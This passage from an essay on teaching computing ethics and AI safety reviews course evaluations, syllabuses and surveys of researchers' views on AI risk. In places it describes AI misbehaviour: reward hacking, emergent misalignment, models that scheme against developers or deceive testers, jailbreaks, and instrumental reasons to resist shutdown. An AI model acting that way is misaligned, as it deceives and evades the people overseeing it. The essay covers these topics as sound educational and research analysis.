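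One of Dougherty's examples is Rice's theorem, which implies, for instance, that no program can correctly determine for every possible program whether it will ever output a password. Students could then look for companies that advertise products claiming to do something similar. Dougherty also applies the theorem to attempts to verify that an AI system is aligned. A lecturer would need to explain that this doesn't make it impossible to verify any AI system. The theorem rules out a checker that works on every program, but engineers can still prove facts about a particular program, especially one written to make the proof possible.

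Another proposal uses reductions, which translate one problem into another so that solving the second also solves the first. Students already construct reductions as exercises. Dougherty would have them add a short comment on a real system that depends on such a translation, naming something that the translation loses. For example, a company that ranks applicants by software treats hiring as a classification problem. In mathematics, a proof guarantees that the answers to the two problems match, but nobody has proved that the applicant the software ranks highest is the best person to hire. Dougherty acknowledges that he defends these ideas only by argument and that researchers still need to test them.

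### What the evaluations found

Of the four links between teaching and conduct (learning, attitudes, judgment and behaviour at work), most evaluations of modules have tested attitudes.

Harvard surveyed students after each class in its pilot. The published results cover nine of the fourteen courses. In each of the nine, at least 80% of respondents found the session interesting. The share who thought it had helped them think more clearly about the moral issues ranged from 60% in an introductory AI course to 100% in a course on data systems. The results show that students liked the classes, but without a survey beforehand they can't show whether attitudes changed, and a student's impression of thinking more clearly is weak evidence of learning. Grosz and colleagues wrote that they still needed to measure effects over several years and compare embedding with other approaches.

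Northeastern surveyed students before and after its modules. *The Effectiveness of Embedded Values Analysis Modules in Computer Science Education* compares the two sets of answers for 189 of 431 students. They reported more favourable attitudes to ethics after the modules and felt better prepared for ethical problems in their careers. The study had no control group, and answers also shifted on a question that the researchers had included as a check, so something other than the modules may have influenced the results. More than half of the students were also missing from the comparison, and those who answered twice may have been the keener ones.

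Toronto's first study, which Diane Horton and colleagues published in 2022, is stronger because it had a control group. In winter 2021, students in a second programming course had two modules on COVID-19 contact tracing. Each student argued from an assigned point of view, such as that of a health professional or someone who cared most about privacy. Students in a different second programming course had no modules. Both groups answered six questions about their interest in ethical issues and their confidence in dealing with them, scored out of a total of 42. Emily Somerset's *Notes on ‘Embedding Ethics in Computer Science Courses’* gives the averages.

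| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two modules (217 students) | 28.14 | 32.39 | +4.25 |
| No modules (624 students) | 27.87 | 28.21 | +0.34 |

The two groups' changes in score differed by 3.9 points, or about two thirds of a point per question. This is roughly 0.6 of a standard deviation, a respectable effect for two short modules. The researchers did not assign students at random, and the groups differed in some ways, including the share of women (24% in the group with modules and 38% in the other). But the two groots started with almost the same scores, which makes it less likely that self-selection explains the result. The study's weakness is that its questions measured confidence, and students can become more confident about handling ethical problems without getting better at it.

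Horton and colleagues then studied students who took modules in several courses. According to Abdalla and colleagues' summary, the 2023 study again found a benefit from a first module, but further modules in the same term did not raise self-reported confidence. Scores fell between terms, and a module in a later term brought them back to the earlier level. Horton and colleagues conclude in their abstract, on the University of Toronto's *Publications and Presentations* page, that a modest number of modules spread over a degree may be enough to sustain positive attitudes.

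This finding counts against Harvard's prediction of a compounding effect, at least for attitudes. If each module built on the last, scores should have kept rising, and the first study's average of about 32 out of 42 suggests they had room to rise. A habit of noticing ethical problems might still grow without any rise in confidence, but the survey would not detect it. Scores also fell between terms, so a survey taken soon after a module may mostly measure a temporary lift. Lena had one module, in her second year. If she followed the Toronto pattern, it would have made her more confident for a while, but much of the gain would have faded before her final year, and so before her first job.

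A third Toronto study, published by Horton and colleagues in 2024, followed students into industrial and research placements. It examined whether students who had taken modules went on to learn more about ethics on their own, were better at recognising ethical issues at work, and felt that the modules had helped them deal with those issues. The results suggested that modules can have these effects, and the researchers called for further assessment. Horton is firmer in the university's article, saying there is evidence that students "are better able to identify ethical issues arising in their work". Of the module evaluations covered here, this one comes closest to the fourth link. But noticing an issue is only the first step towards acting on it, and the evidence that the modules helped comes from the students' own reports.

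*Expanding AI Ethics in Higher Education Technical Curricula* (Jayapal, Hammerman and Chaspari, 2025) is the most useful study for the third link, judgment. It evaluates a 2024 graduate machine learning course at the University of Colorado Boulder that included ethics in its lectures, homework and team project rather than in a single module. Of the 86 students invited, 38 answered a survey in the first week and 66 in the last, but only 33 answered both. The students rated 28 statements about AI and wrote short essays on three cases, saying what concerned them about the system in each, such as one that sorts job applicants by their CVs.

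The ratings did not change significantly. Students already agreed strongly at the start that designers should consider ethics, averaging about 2.5 on a scale that stopped at 3, so the ratings had little room to rise. In their essays, students raised about as many concerns as before but discussed them in a little more depth. Markers scored the discussion of each concern from 0 for no mention to 3 for a complex analysis, and the average rose from 1.40 to 1.60. The essay scores had almost no correlation with the ratings, and a survey of attitudes alone would have shown no effect.

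The improvement warrants caution because it is small, there was no control group, and the students may have used AI tools to write their essays. The markers agreed on how deeply the essays discussed fairness only about half the time, so Jayapal and colleagues left that theme out, although it was central to the course. Two of the cases were also close to the coursework. For example, one essay was about detecting depression from people's voices, and the team project had been to build such a system.

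### Why some instructors leave ethics out

*Incorporating Ethics in Computing Courses* (Smith, Payne and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 138 instructors about a course they taught. Of these, 76 included ethics in the course and 42 did not. Of those 42, 60% said no specific barrier had stopped them, and some thought ethics belonged elsewhere. Others had no control over the curriculum or saw no connection with their subject. One algorithms lecturer was fairly sure the topic raised ethical questions but had not thought of any.

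In the whole sample, 68% agreed that including ethics takes a lot of an instructor's time. Time was also a leading reason for the lack of ethics teaching in the European survey by Stavrakakis and colleagues. Weichert and colleagues describe the group that gave reasons as only about 22 universities that taught no computer ethics, while Abdalla and colleagues describe it as respondents who thought their institutions did not teach enough ethics.

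Dougherty replies that machine learning and software engineering courses are just as crowded but still include ethics. This is a good answer to concerns about class time but not to concerns about preparation. Ready-made material helps with preparation, and 55% of the instructors who taught ethics named online resources as most helpful.

In the European survey, a lack of expertise was a common reason for not teaching ethics, but 67% of the instructors in the Smith survey felt confident that they could include ethics in their classes. That confidence may partly reflect who chose to answer, and one respondent worried that confident colleagues would teach ethics badly. Harvard supplies a philosopher, who can handle three or four courses a term, so a department that wanted modules in 20 courses each term would need five to seven philosophers. Northeastern managed without a doctoral programme in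 philosophy to draw on, so a university does not need Harvard's resources, but it still has to pay someone. Dougherty offers a cheaper approach, in which lecturers need only ask a good question and let students do the reasoning. The risk, much as Martin and Holz warned in the early 1990s, is that nobody in the room can tell a student why an argument fails.

Among instructors who left ethics out of their course, 40% agreed that it takes students' attention away from core computing, but across the whole survey, 76% said that ethics does not take away from students' ability to learn core topics. One way to address this concern is to make the ethical question part of the technical exercise. *Ethics Training Agents* mentions an algorithms course in which students look for the safest path through a map instead of the shortest. They can use the same algorithm for both, with danger in place of distance.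 Comparing exam marks between classes with and without a module would be a fairly easy way to find out whether students learn less of the technical material.

Dougherty takes most seriously the objection that ethics will bring party politics into the classroom. He wants lecturers to ask questions without supplying answers, and to grade students on their reasoning, whatever they conclude. Toronto's teachers use fictional characters with names and backstories so that students can argue for a position without revealing their own. These methods don't help instructors who have no say over course content. Toronto addressed that problem at the department level by planning for a typical computer science student to have at least one ethics module in every year of the degree.

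## 2014 to 2026: AI safety and existential risk enter the classroom

Ethics modules mostly deal with systems that people already use. Much of the early teaching about the possibility of humanity losing control of AI took place in reading groups outside the curriculum.

### From a philosopher's book to reading groups

As early as 2003, the standard AI textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, listed the end of the human race among the possible results of success in AI, along with job losses and a loss of privacy. The list came at the back of a book of about a thousand pages, so many classes probably never got to it. Nick Bostrom made the case for extinction risk at length in *Superintelligence* (2014). He argued that an AI system far more capable than people could pursue a badly chosen goal, and that it would have a reason to stop anyone from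 switching it off, because it could not achieve the goal once it was off.

Elon Musk, Bill Gates and others expressed concern about AI in public, and lecturers had to decide what to tell their students. *Ethical Considerations in Artificial Intelligence Courses* (Burton, Koenig and colleagues, 2017) listed five problems to raise in class: unemployment, killer robots, how AI systems should behave, how people should treat them, and superintelligence. It described the "singularity", a hypothetical point at which AI improves itself beyond human control, as probably less likely than the other problems but with extremely high stakes. One of its teaching cases was Skynet, the AI that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films.

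Roytburg and Miller credit *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper, with turning worries about dangerous AI into a technical research agenda of five problems. The paper's running example was a cleaning robot. The robot might knock over a vase because nobody told it not to (side effects), or cover up a mess so that its camera doesn't detect it (reward hacking). Its owner can't check everything it does (scalable oversight). It might try a wet mop on an electrical socket (safe exploration), and behavior it learned in an office may be dangerous in a factory (robustness to changed conditions). In 2020, a new edition of Russell and Norvig's textbook included a related warning in its first chapter about machines whose fixed objective does not match what people want.

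Students often organised the teaching themselves. The Brown AI Safety Team, a student group, offered eight weekly meetings on alignment and the catastrophic risks of misaligned AI (*BAIST Technical Program Syllabus Fall 2024*, 2024). Each involved about an hour of reading and an hour of discussion. The group presented the meetings as a first step towards a career in safety research. Its *BAIST Policy Program Syllabus* (2025) used the same format for people interested in policy. Princeton AI Alignment, another student group, ran introductory and advanced reading groups and warned that machines with human-level intelligence "will not be beneficial by default".

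Students elsewhere could apply to BlueDot Impact, a nonprofit that runs mentored courses in alignment and governance. The Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, published recorded lectures by its director, Dan Hendrycks, and later a textbook, *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*. In the lectures, Hendrycks used accident models from older branches of engineering, including one by Nancy Leveson, who had investigated the Therac-25 accidents.

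These programmes had a different purpose from most ethics courses. The Brown group openly hoped to produce safety researchers, while a compulsory ethics course is for every computing student, whatever they do later. Roytburg and Miller also report that effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways of doing good, heavily influenced the field and treats reducing existential risk as a moral priority. Students who gave up two hours a week for no credit were probably curious or worried already, so their later careers are weak evidence of how the reading affected them.

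### Courses for credit

*Beyond Prompting* (Tan, Kamioka and Nguyen, 2026) reviewed a selection of courses and found that those at Stanford, Princeton, Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon had much the same structure. Students learned how current models work, studied safety concepts such as robustness, interpretability and alignment, then practised finding failures and proposing remedies. Students ran Berkeley's course, which made it halfway between a reading group and an ordinary course. Carnegie Mellon's course, "Trustworthy AI", covered poisoned training data, models that memorise private information, and jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules.

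Most of those topics concern models that people use now, as does most of Stanford's CS120, "Introduction to AI Safety". The course description lists fairness alongside adversarial attacks and focuses mainly on current methods and their limits. Two lectures on the 2024 schedule clearly dealt with loss of control, one on what intelligence is and whether it wants anything, and the other on how people could supervise advanced AI. The 2025 schedule kept both but made attendance at the lecture on intelligence optional. It also added a session on AI and mental health and listed a guest, Deb Raji, whose paper had criticised computer scientists for teaching AI ethics mostly to one another.

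A course in AI safety or alignment may cover very little about human extinction. UMass Amherst's *CS 690S*, "AI Alignment", surveys how researchers have tried to design objectives for AI systems and control their behaviour, from robots to language models, without adopting a single definition of alignment.

New courses have continued to appear. In autumn 2025, students in UC San Diego's *DSC 291 Safety in Generative AI (Fall 2025)* (2025) had eight homework assignments, a project and a final quiz. In spring 2026, Stanford's *How to make a moral agent* (2026), listed under both computer science and philosophy, covered whether anyone can hold an AI system responsible for what it does. There seems to be no published count of how many universities teach AI safety. Tan and colleagues call their review illustrative, and a count based on titles would miss courses called "Trustworthy AI" and include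 some that don't cover catastrophe.

### Harvard's course in autumn 2025

Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who also works part time at OpenAI, taught the university's first AI safety course in autumn 2025. The graduate course was also open to undergraduates and to students from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The interest form drew 274 responses. Barak (2025) wrote in *AI Safety Course Intro Blog* that he had to limit numbers to allow discussion and control computing costs. Applicants had to complete a "homework zero" before the course began, and the final roll had 65 students.

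The homework, done before the first lecture, was to replicate a version of a result called emergent misalignment. Jan Betley and colleagues had trained a language model to write insecure code without warning the user, and the model also began giving harmful answers to unrelated questions, for instance that AI should enslave humans. Later researchers produced the effect in models small enough for a student to train, and Barak offered to refund up to $40 of computing costs.

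Harvard's *CS 2881R* (2025) lists 13 weekly sessions. Going by their titles, about three dealt mainly with loss of control or catastrophe. They covered self-improving AI, models that scheme against their developers, and the tension between capability and safety. Barak moved his material on catastrophic risks to the session on capability and safety. Another four dealt with effects on society, namely content policies, the economy, emotional reliance on chatbots, and military uses and surveillance. The rest were mostly technical. No session had bias or fairness in its title.

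In many weeks, a group of students also presented a small experiment. One experiment was to give a model impossible tasks or conflicting objectives and see whether it lied. In the session on model specifications, the documents in which companies set out how a model should behave, students wrote their own. For the midterm project, they replicated one of five safety papers with a change, such as different prompts or data. The final project was a short research paper and a poster. This coursework resembles the work of the testers whose results Lena has to judge much more than an essay on privacy law does.

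In Harvard's official evaluation (2025), 44 of the 65 students responded, and the 35 who rated the course overall gave it 4.43 out of 5, against a departmental average of 3.99. Asked whether the course had affected their plans for study or work, 18 of 32 students answered "very much so" or "quite a bit", and only one answered "not at all". About half the class answered that question, and the class had already done homework to get in, so the figures can't show how the course would affect an ordinary student. Some students came out of curiosity. In *CS 2881r AI Safety Week 1 Introduction*, a pure mathematics student says that AI's progress on competition problems drew him to the subject and that he wanted a better idea of what safety means.

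The comments are more informative about how students saw the risks. One student now considered AI safety the world's most important problem. Another took misalignment more seriously but still expected the harm to come from job losses, scams and cyberattacks, and a third had learned "not to fear the rapid growth of AI". About ten students named the questions they found most important, which included overseeing very capable models, malicious users, concentrated power, misinformation and emotional dependence on chatbots, but nobody mentioned discrimination. The students evidently did not all leave with the same view of AI risk, though without answers from before the course, nobody can tell which views it changed.

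A before-and-after survey would have been easy to add. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience of a single event at Harvard this way, asking how likely people thought an existential catastrophe was and how much they had already heard about the arguments.

The sharpest criticism was that the course "takes current industry work on AI safety as gospel". The same student wanted more time to challenge the guest speakers and thought that putting nearly every class on YouTube discouraged controversy. However, 27 of 29 respondents said they were comfortable expressing their views on controversial topics. The complaint about industry has some basis, since eight of the 11 guest lecturers named in the schedule or by Barak worked at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Barak disclosed his conflict of interest in the syllabus, and admitted in *Learnings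 from AI safety course so far* (2025) that he found it easier to get speakers from OpenAI and was not sure how well he was handling the problem. Other universities draw on the same people. Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic was also a guest at Stanford and Princeton that year, and Barak spoke at Princeton.

### The course at Shibaura Institute of Technology

Tan and colleagues taught a more modest course in 2024 at Shibaura Institute of Technology, a private university in Tokyo. They thought Japanese courses tended to teach ethics and general AI literacy but gave students little practice in testing systems for danger. Their course met for three and a half hours once a week for seven weeks. The 35 enrolled students included exchange students with little background in machine learning.

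Students did not have to write code. They learned how models work, then studied topics such as "corrigibility", the degree to which an AI system lets people correct it or switch it off. In groups of five or six, they chose a failure, such as a chatbot making things up, and planned how to test for it and address it. A university with less money than Harvard could copy this design fairly easily.

Nineteen students answered the survey at the end. Sixteen (84%) said they had at least somewhat achieved the goal of reasoning about ethics and safety. Two said they had not achieved it at all, which Tan and colleagues attributed partly to weak backgrounds and the compressed timetable. Several students wanted coding or live demonstrations, and some wanted fewer guest lectures. One group's project became a workshop paper at a leading machine learning conference.

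Tan and colleagues point out that the survey was voluntary, relied on self-report and took place only once. They did not test students before and after the course, or have independent markers score the final reports. The Shibaura students did not have to pass a selection task, so in one respect their answers are a better guide to ordinary students than those of the Harvard students. But 16 of the 35 did not reply, and the result would look very different if most of them learned little.

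Tan and colleagues also reproduce a 2021 survey in which 58% of Japanese students named unemployment as their main moral concern about AI, while 6% named discrimination and 3% malicious AI. The Shibaura timetable has no session on unemployment. Students' worries may not match what safety or ethics lecturers most want to teach.

### A safety syllabus beside an ethics syllabus

Princeton's *COS 598A* (2025), "AI Safety & Alignment", is an advanced seminar with a long published reading list. Stanford's *CS182* (2026), "Ethics, Public Policy, and Technological Change", is the university's jointly taught ethics course.

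| | Princeton, spring 2025 | Stanford, winter 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Readings | Mostly recent research papers, with some law and economics | The ACM's code of ethics, writing by the course's own professors, excerpts from books |
| Assessed work | Research project (50%), debates about papers (35%), participation (15%) | Philosophy paper, group policy assignment, final reflection, two technical assignments and participation (20% each) |
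| Harms | Misuse, badly specified goals, manipulation of users, military escalation, concentrated power | Unfair decisions in criminal justice, surveillance, misinformation, the power of platforms, risks of frontier AI |
| Remedies | Training methods, interpretability, monitoring, attempts to break the model, liability and competition law | Audits, fairness methods, privacy law, content moderation, liability and competition law |

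The courses overlap more than their titles suggest. Princeton's suggested readings include a study by Alexandra Chouldechova and others on software that helps officials screen reports of child maltreatment. Chouldechova was one of the researchers who proved that different measures of fairness can conflict. Stanford's last unit, on frontier AI (the most capable current models), covers "potential risks", national security and whether companies should release models openly, although the outline does not name loss of control.

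The courses differ more in what students practise. In a Princeton debate, one student presents a research paper, two attack it and two defend it. Critics who find the experiments unconvincing must say which experiment is missing. The rest of the class scores the paper before and after the debate, as conference reviewers would. Stanford's students learn to compare moral arguments. For example, a utilitarian might accept an algorithm that predicts reoffending because it makes the public safer, while someone who starts from duties might object that it treats individuals unfairly.

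Lena would need both skills. Princeton's debates would help her judge whether her testers' results support a claim about the model, and Stanford's philosophy paper would help her decide whether the remaining danger is acceptable. An engineer with only the Princeton training might describe the uncertainty precisely but be unable to say how much is acceptable.

### What ethics courses taught in the same years

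Three recent studies of syllabuses show how far ethics courses took up AI safety and existential risk. In *Mapping Social and Environmental Dimensions in AI Ethics Education*, Hooper (2026) analysed 24 syllabuses for AI ethics courses taught between 2023 and 2025 and sorted their topics into four groups.

| Group | Topics | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Present uses of AI and their problems, such as biased algorithms | 127 | 45% |
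| Practical guidance, such as principles of fairness | 93 | 33% |
| Established foundations, such as ethical theories | 56 | 20% |
| Future scenarios, such as human-level AI or the singularity | 9 | 3% |

Each topic counted once per syllabus, so at most nine of the 24 courses (38%) covered any future scenario. That isn't obviously lower than the 26% of courses that had a "future of AI" topic in Garrett and colleagues' earlier study, though the categories differ. Future scenarios make up a small share of the topics mostly because these courses have to cover so many other subjects. Environmental harm, whose neglect is Hooper's main concern, also came up nine times.

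The classification may understate the teaching of AI safety because Hooper reserved the last group for hypothetical scenarios. A class on models that already deceive their testers could be counted under present uses, even if the lecturer taught it out of fear of losing control of AI. The percentages are approximate because the syllabuses came from Google searches and one person coded them, with a second checking the coding.

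Mittal, Parthasarathy and Joshi (2025), in *AI Ethics Education in India*, searched much more widely, collecting 3,395 computing syllabuses from India's 100 top-ranked engineering institutions. They found substantive AI ethics content in 75 of the syllabuses, or 2.2%. The share is low partly because the sample covered computer science and allied fields in general, where AI ethics wouldn't be expected in every course. The depth of the teaching is more concerning. Of the 75 courses, 60% gave AI ethics a single session, only 7% were devoted to it, and none listed an assessment specifically on it.

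Privacy, law and data governance appeared in 42% of the 75 courses, bias and fairness in 18%, and "AI safety and robustness" in 16%. Safety here meant reliability, resistance to attack and secure behaviour, which is closer to the malfunction framing than to loss of control. More than 90% of the syllabuses listed no reading specifically on AI ethics and relied on general textbooks. One of these, Russell and Norvig's, discusses human extinction, so some students may own a book that covers the subject without having had a class on it.

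Andrews and colleagues reviewed American courses on fairness and ethics. The most common main texts were Cathy O'Neil's *Weapons of Math Destruction* (four of the 24 courses), *Fairness and Machine Learning* (three) and *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (two). Fairness was the leading theme in graduate courses, and the themes they reported did not include existential risk. However, they searched for courses using words such as "fairness" and "ethical computing", so they would probably have missed a course titled "AI safety".

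On this evidence, existential risk is mostly taught outside ordinary ethics courses. Some of those courses mention it, but sustained teaching takes place in electives and reading groups, which attract students who are already interested. Even in the electives, extinction is usually a small part of the course.

### The dispute over present and future harms

Many people who teach about bias object to this new subject because discussing a hypothetical takeover leaves less class time and attention for people already being harmed. Courts, employers and hospitals use systems that treat people unfairly, and researchers have measured the damage. Critics also worry about whose fears set the agenda. In Stanford's safety course, the teachers tell students that white men in rich countries wrote much of the recent literature on existential risk, and that they deliberately chose readings from a broader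 range of scholars.

Harvard's course partly supports the objection, since it had no session on fairness and one student complained that the class never discussed the climate impact of language models. But it had more sessions on social effects than on loss of control, and another student, who came to the course interested in bias, privacy and the environment, wrote that it clarified how technical safety research relates to those concerns. The objection applies better to reading groups that cover only catastrophic risk than to the university courses, most of which spend much of their time on failures that already occur.

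People who teach safety can reply that ethics courses leave students unprepared for the worst outcome. Burton and colleagues argued in 2017 that an unlikely problem can still deserve attention if the stakes are high enough. This argument can be abused, because large enough stakes would justify teaching about almost any imaginable disaster. It is stronger if the probability isn't tiny, and Barak warns his students that even forecasters who expect fast AI progress sometimes underestimate how fast it will be. His example is Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had given AI less than an 8% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

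If lecturers wait to teach loss of control until it is a present harm, they will be too late. This shows only that some students should learn about the risk, and a lecturer on a general ethics course could reasonably leave it to a specialist elective. But that elective may have room for only a quarter of applicants, or may not exist.

Present and future concerns also overlap more in the current material than the dispute suggests. Emergent misalignment, for example, happens in models that students can train for less than $40, and it matters both to a company that sells a chatbot today and to someone who fears a much more capable system. A lecturer can use it to ask who is responsible for a harmful answer and whether developers understand what they are building.

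Some teachers have tried to cover both. *I designed an AI safety course (for a philosophy department)* (2023) describes a course on AI risk for students who might know nothing about AI, which combined philosophy, AI safety and the social study of science and technology. The Center for AI Safety's textbook has chapters on machine ethics and governance as well as on controlling individual systems. Hooper, who approaches the subject from ethics, gives lecturers a checklist that includes algorithmic discrimination, existential risk and the water that data centres use. *AI Governance in Higher Education* opens with COMPAS and Amazon's recruiting software, then covers robustness and adversarial attacks, which are also standard topics in safety courses.

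Safety teaching may also affect students' own plans, which a class on bias usually doesn't. In *Call for suggestions*, an online request for ideas for an AI safety course, one reader predicted that many students would conclude that human-level AI was close, rethink their life plans and want advice. A lecturer who adds a single session on existential risk to an ethics course may not have time to advise them.

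*The Essentials of AI for Life and Society* (2025) describes the clearest example of combined teaching for a general audience, an undergraduate course at the University of Texas at Austin that began in 2023 as a one-credit seminar. The course starts with ethical theories and professional codes, then covers bias and fairness in week 10, misinformation in week 11, and "AI Alignment and Existential Threats" in week 13 of 14. Students who would not apply for a safety elective therefore hear about both kinds of harm, but they get about a week on each topic.

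## How researchers and developers describe AI risk

If university teaching has a lasting influence, it should leave some trace in how practitioners describe AI risk. Several teams have surveyed practitioners about these risks, but the answers depend heavily on how the questions are worded. Surveys of researchers also tend to ask about different things than surveys of working developers.

### Surveys of AI researchers

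In 2019, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at leading machine learning conferences. About 17% of those contacted replied, and *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* reports the answers of these 524 respondents. Most wanted AI safety research to be given higher priority, and a large majority opposed work on weapons that kill without a human decision. "Safety" can mean anything from reliable software to keeping control of a superintelligence, and the first result doesn't show which meaning respondents had in mind.

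The best-known figures come from AI Impacts, a research group that has repeatedly surveyed authors at leading AI conferences since 2016. Its 2023 survey, described by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, had 2,778 respondents, about 15% of those contacted. Of these, 1,321 estimated the chance that future AI would wipe out humanity or leave it permanently and severely disempowered. The median estimate was 5%, and the mean was higher, at 16%, because a minority gave very high numbers. Depending on the version of the question, 38% to 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

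The survey has many critics. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* connects it with effective altruism's growing interest in existential threats and reports the common objection that this interest distracts from present harms. AI Impacts' *FAQ* defends the wording. Every respondent who finished the survey answered two questions about outcomes similar to extinction, and the median answer was 5% for three of the four versions used and 10% for the other. This is a good answer to the worry that one odd phrase produced the result, but a weaker one to the complaint that all four versions raised the idea of extinction and asked respondents for a number.

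O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, make that complaint and asked an open question instead: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" In June and July 2024 they emailed 99,516 people who had written recent AI papers and got 4,260 usable responses. Their stated response rate of 7.6% matches the number of people who started the survey, while the usable responses come to 4.3% of those emailed. Of these respondents, 3,718 wrote something for the open question, and the researchers sorted each answer by hand into up to three categories. The table arranges the main categories by the four framings used here.

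| Framing | Categories of worry, with share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malfunction | Poor performance 4.0%, unexplainable "black box" models 3.8% |
| Unfair treatment | Bias 4.5%, inequality 3.8% |
| Misuse or concentration of power | Malicious use 10.6%, incorrect or inappropriate use 9.9%, misinformation 8.8%, concentrated power 3.9% |
| Loss of control | Alignment and control 4.0%, existential risk 3.4%, human disempowerment 1.0% |
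| None of the four | Jobs 7.1%, public misunderstanding of AI 5.4%, hype 5.1% |

O'Donovan and colleagues stress that only 3% of researchers put existential risk first. That figure slightly understates concern about loss of control, which also includes worries about alignment and about people gradually losing influence. With those categories added, the share is at most 8.4%, about the same as the share who named misinformation. Loss of control was still a minority worry in 2024, and misuse was by far the most common.

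The two surveys are compatible. A researcher might give extinction a 10% chance and still say that fake news worries her most, because she sees it every day. Grace and colleagues would count her among those who take extinction seriously, while O'Donovan and colleagues would record misinformation as her main concern. O'Donovan and colleagues also cite a survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Bao and colleagues, in which 41% saw both high risks and high benefits, compared with 21% of the public.

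Respondents' answers placed responsibility for AI risk both on the people who use AI and on those who create it. Nearly a quarter of the answers to the open question were about other people using AI badly, carelessly or too much, while two thirds of respondents agreed that an AI system's creators should be responsible for what it does in the world.

### Surveys of working developers

Most of these respondents were academics (77% of O'Donovan and colleagues' sample worked in universities or research organisations). Surveys of working developers usually ask about ethical principles or problems in the respondents' own products, so they can't be compared directly with the surveys of researchers.

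In *An Empirical Study on Decision-Making Aspects in Responsible Software Engineering for AI* (2025), many participants said they felt highly responsible for the ethical implications of what they built, and most rated their understanding of ethical principles as moderate or good. Around 30% never worked with experts in fields such as ethics or law, and only about 4% always did. This leaves few people who could correct developers who overestimate their understanding.

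*Who Speaks for Ethics?* (2025) surveyed 217 software practitioners about abstract principles, such as transparency, and concrete problems, such as misinformation and censorship. Women and members of other marginalised groups reported ethical concerns more often. Similarly, O'Donovan and colleagues found that 8% of women and 4% of men among researchers named bias as their main worry. People who are more likely to be treated unfairly may notice unfairness sooner, whether or not they have taken an ethics course.

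For *AI Where It Matters* (2025), developers at Microsoft were given eight principles for AI tools, including reliability and safety, privacy and security, fairness, and transparency, and chose the five most important. This format ranks principles well but is a poor measure of concern, since a developer who cares about only one must still choose four others. The question was also about tools that developers use themselves, and someone choosing a coding assistant has little reason to think about job applicants rejected by AI or about human extinction.

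*Ethics by Configuration* (2026) examines the instruction files developers write for AI coding agents, rather than relying on what developers tell researchers. The study searched these files for statements related to Australia's AI ethics principles. The statements mostly concerned developers, with less about end users or society at large. This may reflect a narrow view of who can be harmed, but it may also reflect the purpose of the files. An engineer who is deeply worried about discrimination might never think to mention it in instructions for formatting code.

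Developers do not seem to have been asked an open question about AI in general in any of these studies, so it is hard to say how many would bring up loss of control unprompted.

### Field's survey of 111 experts

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) investigates why experts' estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe, informally called "P(doom)", range from near zero to 99%. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and about 10% replied. The 111 respondents rated their familiarity with eight technical concepts and their agreement with nine statements about AI. The published percentages for occupation are consistent with a group of 86 people (57 academics, 14 people in industry, 8 safety researchers and 7 others), so the averages for industry and safety come from very few people.

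| Statement | Agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.7 | 4.0 | 3.7 |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AI | 51% | 3.7 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 43% | 1.6 | 3.3 | 3.6 |
| Future AIs will be tools without goals of their own | 37% | 2.6 | 3.1 | 3.5 |
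| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.3 | 2.9 | 2.7 |

The last three columns give average answers from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The abstract rounds the 77% up to 78%.

Field found that answers to the last three statements tended to go together, and called this outlook "AI as a controllable tool". Answers to the first two also went together, as part of an outlook called "AI as an uncontrollable agent". The two outlooks differ mainly on whether advanced AI will have goals of its own. If it won't, a catastrophe could only come from human misuse or a correctable mistake, and the off switch is a reasonable safeguard.

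These clusters of beliefs don't by themselves show that experts fall into two camps, though. If 77% think researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% think such risks are overstated, at least a fifth must think both. The two views are compatible, since a person can believe that newspapers exaggerate a danger and still want engineers to work on it.

One of the concepts was instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same intermediate ones. For example, a system designed to find new medicines and one designed to win at stock trading would both fail if switched off, and both would do better with more computing power and money. Each therefore has a reason to resist being switched off and to acquire resources, although nobody programmed it to do either. Bostrom's argument about the off switch in *Superintelligence*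 is a case of this. The idea matters to the dispute because it explains how a harmless goal could make a system dangerous. It applies only if the system pursues a goal across many situations, which people who see AI as a tool deny.

According to Field's abstract, only 21% of respondents "had heard of" instrumental convergence, but the results section shows that this figure counts only those who knew it well or a fair amount. Another 63% were unfamiliar with it, meaning they had never heard of it or had only heard of it, and about 16% knew a little. So more than 21% had heard the term, though most respondents probably could not have explained it. The alignment problem was much better known, with 33% unfamiliar. Some ordinary machine learning concepts were also not widely known, and 41% were unfamiliar with Markov random fields, a type of statistical model.

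### Why the least familiar were the least concerned

Respondents who knew less about safety concepts tended to be less concerned. Among those less familiar with scalable oversight (supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 41% thought we can always turn AI off, compared with 15% of those who knew it well or fairly well. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research more than from disagreeing with it. If so, teaching the concepts should make people more concerned. But the link may also arise because worried people seek out the concepts, or because people pick up both the worry and the vocabulary from friends and colleagues.

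Respondents who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to think catastrophic risks are overstated, but the correlation was fairly weak (−0.23), with familiarity accounting for about 5% of the variation in answers. The safety researchers may be responsible for most of this correlation. They averaged 1.6 on the statement that the risks are overstated, while everyone else averaged about 3.3, and presumably nearly all of them knew the concept well. On a rough calculation, eight such people in a group of 86 would produce a correlation of about −0.2 even if familiarity made no difference to anybody else. They had also chosen to work on AI safety, so they are poor evidence that learning the concepts changed their minds.

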